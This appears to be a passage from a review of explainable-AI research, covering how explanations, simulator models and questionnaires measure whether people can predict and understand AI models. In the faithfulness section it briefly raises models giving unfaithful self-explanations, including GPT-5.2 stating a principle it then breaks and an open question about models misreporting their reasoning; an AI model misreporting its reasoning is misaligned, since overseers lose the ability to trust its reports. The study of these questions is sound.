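| Post-hoc explanation | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Isolated words did not help people predict language models, much as they had not helped people predict text classifiers. Attributions rewritten in fluent prose helped less than a fixed template that quoted the influential sentence.

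Most of the large gain from chains of thought probably came from information about the passage rather than about the particular model. Such information would help anyone work out how a competent reader would answer. When GPT-5-mini used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models, its accuracy still rose by an average of 18.2 points, so about three quarters of the benefit carried over to models that had not written the reasoning.

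### Explanations from newer models

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models might explain themselves better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including some of the leading ones at the time, such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made yes-or-no judgements from short descriptions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave. They also chose between two outcomes in moral dilemmas. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, with and without the model's explanation of its first answer. To keep the similar cases realistic, the researchers took most of them from real records that differed from the original in at most two details.

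Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Because a predictor that is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues also express the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A rise from 70% to 80%, for example, is a third of the possible 30-point gain. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37% on this measure. Gains were smallest for the moral dilemmas (6% on average) and largest for diabetes diagnosis (43%).

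Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that answers the same question differently on different runs is not fully predictable. Explanations from Qwen3-32B, one of the models, produced a normalised gain of 36%, but even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would reach only 78%.

In 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

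All the predictors in this experiment were language models, so the experiment does not show that people would gain as much. Hong and Roth's volunteers gained far less from GPT-4's explanations, but they also answered a different kind of question.

### How an explanation can help without being faithful

Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model on related inputs, and they treat better prediction as evidence of faithfulness. The usual definition concerns what actually drives the model. Under that definition, an explanation can be faithful without helping an observer predict the model, or the reverse. Chen, Zhong and colleagues give the example of a model's raw weights, which are perfectly faithful but useless to a human reader.

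The opposite case, where an explanation gives the wrong reason but still helps people predict, is more important in practice. One example is the decision tree that used applicants' age where the hiring system used years of experience.

An explanation can also help by supplying facts about the task. To see how much this matters, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The substitutes could not draw on inside knowledge of the original model, but they provided about 90% of the benefit. For example, explanations from GPT-5 models gave a normalised gain of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for the substitutes. The original explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this difference as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, though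 any such knowledge would account for only a small part of the help their explanations give.

If an explanation improves predictions of a model's behaviour, it contains usable information about how the model behaves on cases like those in the test. That is enough for a user who wants to know what to expect from similar questions. The improvement does not show that the stated reasons caused the answer. It also does not show that explanations would stay informative if a model had an incentive to misreport its reasoning, which Mayne and colleagues leave as an open question.

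An explanation that doesn't improve predictions may still be faithful, because it may be irrelevant to the follow-up, like Anchor's rule about the word "bittersweet". If the explanation states a general principle and the model then breaks it, as GPT-5.2 did, that is stronger evidence that the explanation is unfaithful, though a single pair of answers could still reflect random variation.

Direct tests have not settled whether models' explanations of their own answers are faithful either. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that existing tests do not suit these explanations, partly because they treat a single run as definitive even though both answers and explanations vary between runs. Asking for an explanation can also make a model's answers less accurate,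 so a model may behave differently when people learn about it through explanations than when they use it without them.

### Guessing what a model can do

Most users judge what else a model can do from what they have seen it get right and wrong, without ever studying its explanations. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) investigated how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these before-and-after pairs, on questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to arithmetic.

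For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The changes they did make followed a fairly regular pattern, and BERT, a small language model, learned to predict which pairs would cause them. Its predictions suggest that people are more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average probabilities of 46% and 32%. People become less confident that a model can answer harder questions after it fails an easy one, but seeing it answer an easy question correctly makes little difference.

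This way of generalising works for human experts, but language models can have odd combinations of strengths. Llama 2 70B correctly calculated an economic quantity and then got a basic sum wrong. It also kept track of the players' positions in one story about a football match, but not in another with almost the same wording.

A more capable model may do worse in practice if users overestimate what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. Suppose a user gives the first model ten arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. The user assumes that the second model can do all mathematics and gives it ten questions of each type, of which it gets 20 right and 10 wrong. The second model does worse overall if its ten wrong answers do more harm than its ten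 extra right answers do good.

To see whether this happens with real models, they compared BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the performance of eight models: Alpaca 7B, three sizes of Llama 2, StripedHyena Nous 7B, Mistral Instruct 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model received a score of

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

averaged over pairs of questions and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, b is the person's estimated probability that it will, and α is how much a mistake matters. A person with a given α should use the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α).

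At a threshold of 50% (α = 1), GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) and Alpaca lowest (0.466). At a threshold of 99%, the order reversed, with GPT-4 at 0.379 and Alpaca at 0.392. The score at 99% mostly reflects how much people would doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. The figures imply that people would give either model a slightly better than 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, so the reversal is tiny. GPT-4 probably came last because it answers more questions correctly, and each correct answer raises people's expectations for the next question, even when it will get that one wrong.

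The survey did not name any model, and people saw only one answer before they revised their estimate. Regular users see hundreds of answers and may learn where a particular model is weak. All eight models are also old, and later ones can do far more of these tasks.

### Judging an answer on the screen

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. Users normally do not see this probability. The 301 participants read questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

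The researchers looked for a "calibration gap" and a "discrimination gap" between people and models. The calibration gap is the difference in how well people's confidence and the model's own confidence match the model's accuracy. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people and the model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

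People overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the standard explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then had the models write explanations that varied in length and certainty. Both gaps narrowed when the explanations used uncertain wording for answers in which the model had low internal confidence and confident wording for the rest.

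The amount of overestimation may differ in everyday use. The researchers chose questions spread roughly evenly across the models' levels of confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Participants who expected the accuracy they were used to would have overestimated the models on these questions. This problem affects the findings on length and wording less, because they come from comparing explanations with each other.

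Matching the wording to the model's confidence also helps only as far as that confidence is accurate. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that the commercial models of 2026 were still overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A user who relied on such a model's confidence would trust it too much on hard tasks, where users are least able to check the answer.

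## Can a language model stand in for the person in these tests?

In automated simulatability, a language model called the simulator takes the human participant's place. It receives what a participant would read, including any explanations, and predicts the explained model's outputs. Mayne and colleagues used only language models as predictors when they tested 18 models' explanations.

Using a language model in place of people is popular because it is cheap. Hase and Bansal's experiment had too few participants to tell most explanation methods apart. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, ran 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator for about $7. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, note that some jobs are too large for people, such as checking an explanation of every neuron in a language model.

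A simulator's score is evidence about people only if explanations affect the simulator and people in similar ways. Suppose the bank wants to know which of two explanations would better help new loan officers predict its model. A simulator that can already predict how lenders usually decide may score no better with an explanation that would teach a new officer a lot. It may also score better with a table of 200 weights that no officer could use. The bank can accept a simulator that scores higher than its officers, as long as the same explanation leads to the higher score for both.

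### Simulators trained for the task

Early simulators were small networks trained for the purpose. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi and colleagues trained "student" networks to imitate a "teacher", a BERT classifier of film reviews. Some students also learned which words in each training review an explanation method had marked as important. No student received explanations during the test. The students trained on thousands of reviews, far more than participants in an experiment could study.

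The most useful explanations came from the teacher's attention weights, which control how much the network draws on each word. They made BERT-based students 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points more accurate. LIME was among the least useful methods.

Pruthi and colleagues then gave a similar task to 30 crowdworkers, using reviews on which the teacher was wrong half the time. Workers predicted 69% of outputs correctly after seeing attention explanations, 68% after LIME and 75% after randomly chosen words. None of these differences was statistically significant. The result doesn't support the students' ranking for people, but the groups were too small to show that it is wrong. One training method also pushed the student's own attention towards the marked words, and nothing comparable happens when a person reads a highlighted review.

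*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence for simulators. The researchers trained simulators on the information that participants would see, then gave the same tasks to people, with 20 participants for each explanation. One task was to say whether a model's output would rise if a certain feature increased. Another was to detect whether someone had filled gaps in the model's training data with average values. The explanations were LIME, SHAP (which divides the credit for an output among the features) and GAM (a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature).

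| Explanation | Effect of a feature: simulator | Effect of a feature: people | Data fault: simulator | Data fault: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

In both tasks, the explanations that clearly helped the simulator also clearly helped people. With them, the simulator was nearly perfect, but people were right only about two thirds of the time. Smaller differences did not carry over to people. On the first task, SHAP raised the simulator's score by almost 5 points, but people with SHAP did no better than people without it. Chen, Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend using simulators to choose which explanations to test on people.

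They also found that LIME helped a simulator most in forward simulation, as it had helped Hase and Bansal's participants. This match is less convincing because the simulator received an explanation with every test case, and LIME's explanations could reveal the answer.

### Simulators that only need a prompt

A large language model needs no special training for this role, because researchers can put the examples and explanations in its prompt. In the ALMANACS benchmark, by Mills and colleagues, GPT-4 predicts how likely two smaller language models are to answer "yes" to questions on topics such as moral dilemmas and hiring. The researchers chose questions with no objectively correct answer, so that GPT-4 could not predict the answers just by knowing the correct ones. Before each prediction, they gave GPT-4 ten similar questions with the smaller model's answers. None of the four kinds of explanation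 they tested reliably improved GPT-4's predictions.

Either the explanations contained little useful information or GPT-4 failed to use it. Mills and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could use a good explanation by building an artificial model whose rule they knew. They measured error with a score that is zero when the predicted and actual probabilities match. A vague but true description of the rule cut GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. GPT-4 could therefore use an informative explanation, at least of a simple rule.

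Ten people then spent 40 hours each predicting answers to a sample of the questions. Overall, explanations made no clear difference to them either. But on the hiring questions, some explanations helped people and not GPT-4, which was already the better predictor on almost every topic. Mills and colleagues infer that the benchmark is more likely to miss a benefit than to report a false one. This is plausible because a simulator that learns more from the examples has less left to learn from explanations.

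ConSim applies the method to concept-based explanations. An algorithm finds patterns in a classifier's internal activity, and the explanation describes each pattern, or "concept", by the words that activate it most strongly. The test has three phases:

1. The simulator reads a description of the task and, in some conditions, the concepts that matter most for each class.
2. It usually studies examples with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts behind each output.
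3. It predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts, without explanations.

Poché and colleagues compared five ways of finding concepts, using GPT-4o-mini in place of a person. Three, including sparse autoencoders, ranked above having no explanation, and two ranked below it. Two Gemini models gave nearly the same ranking.

The explanations made no detectable difference when GPT-4o-mini could see the real names of the classes. They helped only when the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself, without using the concepts in the explanations, when it had the real names.

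### High scores from class names alone

Two of the ConSim researchers and new co-authors investigated this suspicion in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026). They repeated the ConSim experiments with new classifiers and added two kinds of explanation, feature attributions and written reasons. The classifiers sorted biographies by occupation, news stories by topic, film reviews by sentiment and short texts by emotion. Four language models with up to 15 billion parameters acted as simulators. Every prompt described the task and named the classes, and the rest of the prompt varied by condition.

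| Condition | Concepts for each class | 20 examples with outputs | Explanation of each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | No | No | None |
| B2 | No | Yes | None |
| C1 | Yes | No | None |
| C2 | Yes | Yes | None |
| C3 | Yes | Yes | Concepts |
| A | No | Yes | Influential words |
| R | No | Yes | Written reasons |

B1 is the baseline for C1, and B2 is the baseline for the other explanations. For three of the simulators, concepts generally raised scores by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Influential words significantly helped only one of the three, and written reasons did not reliably help any of them. The fourth simulator, Llama 3.1 8B, scored lower with every kind of explanation.

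In condition B1, the simulator has no information about the classifier, yet B1 scores exceeded 0.7 on several datasets. The researchers had chosen the texts so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on half. If *c* is the share of its correct outputs that the simulator matches, and *e* is the share of its errors that the simulator matches, then

score = ½c + ½e.

A simulator that always gave the true answer would have *c* = 1 and *e* = 0, for a score of 0.5. Since *c* cannot exceed 1, a score of 0.7 requires *e* to be at least 0.4, which means the simulator matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, and more if it missed any correct outputs.

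The simulator had never seen this classifier make a mistake, so it must have reached the same wrong answers independently. Perhaps some surgeons' biographies read like those of other physicians, or some of the official labels were doubtful. A simulator can therefore score well, even on a balanced test, by making the same mistakes as the classifier.

The opposite happened with film reviews from IMDB. Given only the task and class names, every simulator identified the true sentiment more than 90% of the time. But whatever the prompt contained, they matched the classifier on only 45% to 53% of the reviews, because they were judging the reviews instead of imitating the classifier.

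Poché and colleagues propose that simulators mostly rely on what they already know about the task, and that explanations change their answers only slightly. On average, any two conditions led to the same prediction for 77% to 90% of texts. Even very different explanations could produce the same score. In a test about dentists, physicians and surgeons, two methods both averaged 0.712, although one gave "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as its main concept for dentists and the other listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against the person being a dentist. Telling the simulator to reproduce another classifier's output, even when it disagreed with that output, generally lowered scores.

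Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. This fits the proposal, because prior knowledge is less useful there. But small gains could also mean that the explanations contained little information about the classifier, and Poché and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that simulators ignore explanations. An artificial classifier with a known rule, like the one in ALMANACS, could help separate the two possibilities.

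### A baseline that wins by revealing the labels

Hiding the class names prevents a simulator from answering with its own classification, unless the explanation reveals what the classes are. If an explanation links "Class_0" to scalpels and operations, the simulator can work out that Class_0 means "surgeon" and classify the texts itself.

Poché and colleagues showed this with a baseline that uses the class names as the concepts. Its explanation for the output "surgeon" is just "surgeon", which gives no information about how the classifier decides. When the real class names were visible, this baseline scored almost the same as no explanation. When they were hidden, it scored 13.8 points higher than no explanation and 2.2 points higher than the best genuine method, a sparse autoencoder. Removing class names from the explanations would not solve the problem, because related words can give the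 same clue.

This weakens the original ConSim result, because explanations had clearly helped only when the class names were hidden. The genuine methods may have revealed something about the classifiers as well as the labels, but their scores do not show how much they revealed about each.

To make these tests more reliable, Poché and colleagues recommend including many of the classifier's errors and adding a baseline that leaks the labels. They advise researchers to use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report the results for each separately. They also advise repeating the test enough times to get stable estimates, and reporting the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance. They recommend new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't solve from prior knowledge. They note that their findings may not apply to larger models. A stronger simulator might make better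 use of explanations, but it could also solve more of the tasks by itself.

These steps would make it clearer what a simulator learned from an explanation, but not whether people would learn the same thing. The close agreement between ConSim's three simulators does not settle this either, because language models may share shortcuts that people do not use.

### How closely simulators match people

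ConSim relies on earlier evidence from *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) that simulators and people give similar results. That study repeated one published experiment with seven language models in place of the participants. In the original, people saw explanations from an app that judged either whether a driver was over the alcohol limit or whether a chemical was safe. They rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the app's outputs for new cases and reported their confidence.

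The original researchers tested how the topic, the type of explanation and the combination of the two affected each of these three measures, giving nine results. The best language models reproduced six of them. They did best on predictions and worst on confidence. Agreement with the human results depended on the set-up, and averaging several runs generally improved it. Someone with no human results to compare against would not know which set-up to trust. The original study may also have been in the models' training data.

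Six of nine results from one experiment are weak support for replacing participants in other experiments. ConSim (Poché et al.) acknowledges that there is "no actual proof" that people would rank the explanations in the same order.

Language models also differ from people when they play the users of an AI agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 models with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative than the people and varied less. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong, which could change how often the agent succeeded. They often rated the agent more favourably than people did.

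### Which conclusions need people

A simulator can show that an explanation contains usable information about a model, if the test rules out leaks and compares the result with a baseline. It can also help researchers choose which of many explanations to test on people. But an explanation that doesn't improve a simulator's predictions might still help people, as some did on the hiring questions in ALMANACS.

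Researchers need human participants if they want to claim that an explanation helps people predict a model, or to say how much it helps, as Hong and Roth did for GPT-4's explanations. They also need participants to measure perceived understanding and trust, because these are facts about the person. In the app experiment, language models reproduced people's confidence badly, so a simulator's confidence rating is a poor substitute for a person's.

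The same applies to whether explanations help people make better decisions. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility (how coherent and understandable it seems to people) and its utility (whether it helps users achieve their goal). The thesis includes an automated framework for evaluating highlighted words, but it uses a user study to explore how evidence and explanations help people check an AI's fact-checking verdicts.

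## Can people predict a model, or feel they understand it, without understanding it?

Ben and Cora predicted 90% of the lending model's recommendations. The bank could also have asked them to state the model's rule or say whether they understood the model. When researchers collect predictions, stated rules and self-ratings from the same people, the three measures often give different results.

### Predictions from partly wrong explanations

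Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected all three in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, which investigated whether more faithful explanations help people understand a model better. Developers often score explanation methods for faithfulness by computer and assume that a higher score helps users. The paper discusses three earlier experiments in which deliberately wrong explanations made people worse at identifying birds or architectural styles, or at solving logic puzzles. Explanations in those experiments were either right or wrong, with nothing in between. The experiments also measured how well people did the task with the AI's help, so the harm could have come from misplaced reliance.

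Baer and colleagues simulated the AI because they had to know what determined each output to set faithfulness at exact levels. Each test item was a line of 200 points that wandered up and down at random. They added a peak if the AI's answer was "Class A" and a valley if it was "Class B". The peak or valley was 30 points wide and could be anywhere on the line. The random part of the line had bumps of similar size, so people couldn't tell by eye which bump mattered.

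The explanation was a heatmap that highlighted part of the line. At 100% correctness, the highlight covered the added peak or valley. For the other levels, the researchers moved the highlight sideways until 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the peak or valley. The heatmap didn't show which class the AI had chosen, so it could stay on the screen during the test.

The 200 online participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and each saw explanations at only one level of correctness. They predicted the AI's answer for 20 practice items and saw the actual answer after each one. They then predicted 20 more without feedback and described the pattern they thought the AI used. Guessing would score 50%.

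| Correctness of explanations | 100% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 51 | 51 | 50 | 48 |
| Average prediction accuracy | 69.0% | 62.5% | 54.4% | 52.5% |
| Named the right rule | 14 | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| Named a wrong rule | 31 | 25 | 37 | 33 |
| Named no rule | 6 | 9 | 9 | 13 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Accuracy was an estimated 6.6 percentage points lower at 85%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues had decided in advance that a loss of 10 points, or two extra errors in 20, would matter, and they could not rule out a loss of that size.

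They think there may be a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors in the explanation make no difference. A steady decline would fit the results about as well. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points at the first step and 8.1 at the second. That left the 70% group only 4.4 points above guessing, so accuracy had little room to fall further at 55%.

Of the 51 people who saw fully correct explanations, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 outputs, while many of the others were close to guessing. Nobody who saw explanations that were 70% or 55% correct predicted more than 15. Fully correct explanations therefore made good predictions possible but did not ensure them. Some people may have predicted poorly because they considered only the heatmap. When asked for the AI's rule, six of the 51 described only the highlighted areas and did not mention the line itself.

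The simulated AI never made a mistake, so its rule was also the correct rule for the task. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a faithful explanation describes a model that has learned the wrong rule. Baer and colleagues suggest testing this next.

### Good predictions without the right rule

Only 12 of the 23 successful predictors named the right rule. Nine named a wrong one and two named none. These 11 people had probably still learned something that let them predict the AI, since someone guessing has about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more out of 20 right.

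Participants may have known the rule without being able to put it into words. Baer and colleagues take this possibility seriously because the lines were abstract and unfamiliar, and participants had only a few sentences to describe them. The answers were also hard to classify. Two people coded them independently and agreed on 86.5% before discussing the rest.

Some people may also have learned a different rule that usually gave the same answers. Suppose a participant thinks the AI chooses Class A when the highlighted stretch is higher, on average, than the rest of the line. They will often predict its choice correctly, because a peak raises the average, but like the careers consultant who went by society membership, they are using a different rule from the AI's.

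People may also have learned to use the heatmap without forming any theory about the AI, perhaps by associating certain highlighted shapes with each class. They could then predict the AI's answers as long as every new line came with an accurate heatmap, but without the heatmap they would have no reason to expect one answer over the other.

### Knowing how a model works without predicting it

Some people showed the opposite mismatch, naming the right rule but predicting the model's outputs poorly. Of the 17 people who named the rule after seeing explanations that were 85% correct, nine predicted fewer than 16 outputs correctly. With fully correct explanations, 12 of the 14 people who named the rule predicted at least 16. Misplaced highlights may explain the difference, since knowing that a peak means Class A doesn't help someone who is looking at the wrong bump. However, the groups are small,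 and Baer and colleagues note that a brief mention of "peaks" could count as the right rule even if the person had not fully understood it.

People may know how a more complex model works and still have no practical way to work out its output. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) used a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, to estimate the risk that a borrower would miss a loan payment. A developer who could see all 100 trees could explain every step from an application to its risk score, but she couldn't carry out the steps in her head. Chromik and colleagues expect that people will probably never be able to predict such complex models correctly.

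Someone could predict the same model's output perfectly without knowing its mechanism. The model used seven facts about each applicant. Five had two possible values, one had three and one had four, so there were only 2⁵ × 3 × 4 = 384 different applications. If the bank printed the model's output for each one, a loan officer could look up every answer without knowing that the model contained trees.

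The developer fails the prediction test because her memory and speed are limited, not because she lacks knowledge of the model. She has the 100 trees, so given enough time she could calculate any output and say which branch to change to alter it. A critic might say that she doesn't understand the model if she can't predict it, and only knows how random forests work in general, but that describes someone who has never seen the trees.

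More time would not help a person predict the random part of a system's choices. Suppose a lender approves borderline applications by a random draw, with a 70% chance of approval. Someone who knows exactly how the draw works can do no better than predict approval every time, and will be right about 70% of the time. Someone who knows nothing about the draw but assumes that lenders approve most people would make the same predictions and be right just as often. The same limit applies to language models that choose their words partly at random.

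### The illusion of explanatory depth

People may also believe they understand a system when they can neither predict it nor state its rule. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found in 2002 that people overestimate how well they understand everyday things, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure:

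1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items worked.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

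People rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. Later researchers estimated the drop in two of the original studies at about half a standard deviation. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

Gaviria and Corredor note that psychologists still disagree about the cause. Chromik and colleagues summarise several causes that Rozenblit and Keil suggested. People who can name the parts of a device may assume they know how the parts work together. People also find it hard to know what a complete explanation would contain, and most get little practice at giving one.

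Ambiguous language may add to the problem. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can mean either how to operate a device or how its mechanism works. A loan officer who agrees that she understands how a model works may mean only that she knows how to read its risk score. Another possible cause, according to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, is that people feel they know whatever they could easily find out from a search engine or an AI.

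### What happens when people test their own understanding

Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion in people with little technical knowledge of AI. In one study, a moderator supervised 40 participants by video, mostly young adults recruited through a university. Another study had 107 participants, who worked online without supervision.

Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with the model's risk estimate for each. Colours showed how much each fact about the applicant had raised or lowered the estimate, according to SHAP. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one applicant's estimated risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could view new sets of requests, or invent an applicant and see the result.

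At each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 1 meant they could name the facts the model used, and 4 meant they understood which facts mattered more than others. A 7 meant they also understood the effect of particular values and how these combined.

| When participants rated their understanding | Supervised (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the model's outputs alone | not asked | 4.33 |
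| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting its outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how well they had predicted | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Between exploring the explanations and seeing their results, 63% of the supervised participants and 72% of the online participants lowered their rating of how well they understood the model. Of the eight prediction questions, the supervised participants answered 2.85 correctly on average and the online participants 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing, so they had learned only a little about the model.

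Describing the model clearly lowered ratings only in the supervised group, whose members spent about 11 minutes on the description, while the online group spent 7. Making the predictions did not significantly lower ratings in either group. Most people apparently couldn't tell how badly they were doing until they saw the answers.

Six supervised participants thought aloud as they explored the table, and their comments suggest how they became overconfident. Some built general rules from a few striking cases. One decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk but missed the effect of another fact, such as the applicant's gender. These participants could follow the explanation of an individual output but struggled to judge how typical it was of the model.

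The drop in ratings does not directly measure how much people had overestimated themselves. Six of the eight questions asked for the risk within a band of about 20 percentage points, so a person could know which facts mattered most, and deserve a rating of 4, but still choose the wrong band. A disappointing score might also have led some people to rate themselves too low.

Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) give another reason for caution in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*. People rated their understanding of one device lower after trying to explain a completely different one. For example, someone might feel less sure about zippers after trying to explain how a helicopter flies. In a second experiment, ratings fell by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale for the device people had tried to explain, and by 0.44 points for the other devices. Ratings also fell by 0.19 points in a control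 group that only copied out a description of a bedroom.

Part of the usual drop may therefore come from giving a second rating, or from a general loss of confidence. Chromik and colleagues had no comparable control group, but their participants' ratings fell by 0.87 and 1.11 points, much more than those of the people who copied text. The online participants also rated themselves two more times after exploring the explanations and before seeing their results, and these ratings barely changed. Repeated rating is therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop, though a general loss of confidence could explain some of it.

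### What the Explanation Satisfaction Scale measures

Most studies ask about perceived understanding only once and never give people a reason to reconsider. Many use the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a questionnaire Hoffman and colleagues introduced in 2018. They began with nine statements and asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They dropped a statement about irrelevant details because many people found it confusing.

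Hoffman and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, meaning that answers to the different statements tend to go together. They then asked eight volunteers to rate good and bad explanations of things such as cruise control. The good ones scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The bad explanations were sparse and contained errors and irrelevant details, so they were probably easier to recognise as bad than a polished explanation that misrepresents a model.

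Baer and colleagues describe the scale as widely used but not psychometrically validated. That seems fairer than Hoffman and colleagues' conclusion that it was valid, because eight volunteers are too few to show that a scale separates good explanations from bad ones, and none of these checks compared people's ratings with what they knew.

Researchers still use the scale. The version in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) has eight statements, beginning with "Based on the explanations, I understand how the trained model works." Others are about whether the explanations are useful, show how accurate the model is, or help the person judge when to trust it. The total score therefore combines perceived understanding with these other opinions.

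Baer and colleagues used five statements adapted from the scale and analysed them separately. The answers correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with prediction accuracy (0.24 at most, averaged across the four groups). The statements therefore measured something in common, but mostly not the ability to predict the AI.

The ratings were more informative when the explanations were fully correct, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.43. At lower levels of correctness, most correlations were close to zero. Among people who saw fully correct explanations, 59% said they understood how the AI worked. That share fell only to 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%. In the 55% group, about 18 of the 48 people said they understood, but only two of the 48 could name the rule. A developer relying on the ratings would have had little warning that the explanations were failing.

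### Empty explanations and newer questionnaires

People can also be satisfied with an explanation that gives them no useful information. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for someone to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. After each of ten practice cases, one group saw only the right answer, which came from a calculator. Another group also saw an empty explanation, for example that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. A third saw an informative one, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments.

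All three groups then worked through ten new cases without explanations. Answers were off by an average of 2.87 years in the group that had earlier seen no explanations, 3.05 in the group that had seen empty ones and 2.52 in the group that had seen informative ones. The informative group did clearly better than the empty group. Its advantage over the no-explanation group was not statistically significant on this measure, but it was significant for the bonuses participants earned for accuracy.

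The two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave them. This is not very surprising, because two of the three satisfaction statements were about whether people had enjoyed the agent or enjoyed working with it. A comparison of how much each group said the explanations had helped them was inconclusive.

People who made smaller errors rated the explanations as more helpful (the correlation between rating and error was −0.32). But they had seen their error after each test answer, so they may have judged the explanations by their own results. Shymanski and colleagues found that ratings were more closely related to how well people did than to which explanations they received.

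Researchers have recently developed questionnaires with more thorough statistical checks. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) measures how well people think they understand the individual facts that a model uses, such as an applicant's income. It has an eight-statement version for numerical facts and a nine-statement version for categorical facts. A factor analysis, which tests whether answers group together in the expected way, supported the structure of both. *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* (Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, 2026) presents scales that measure how transparent a technology seems to its users.

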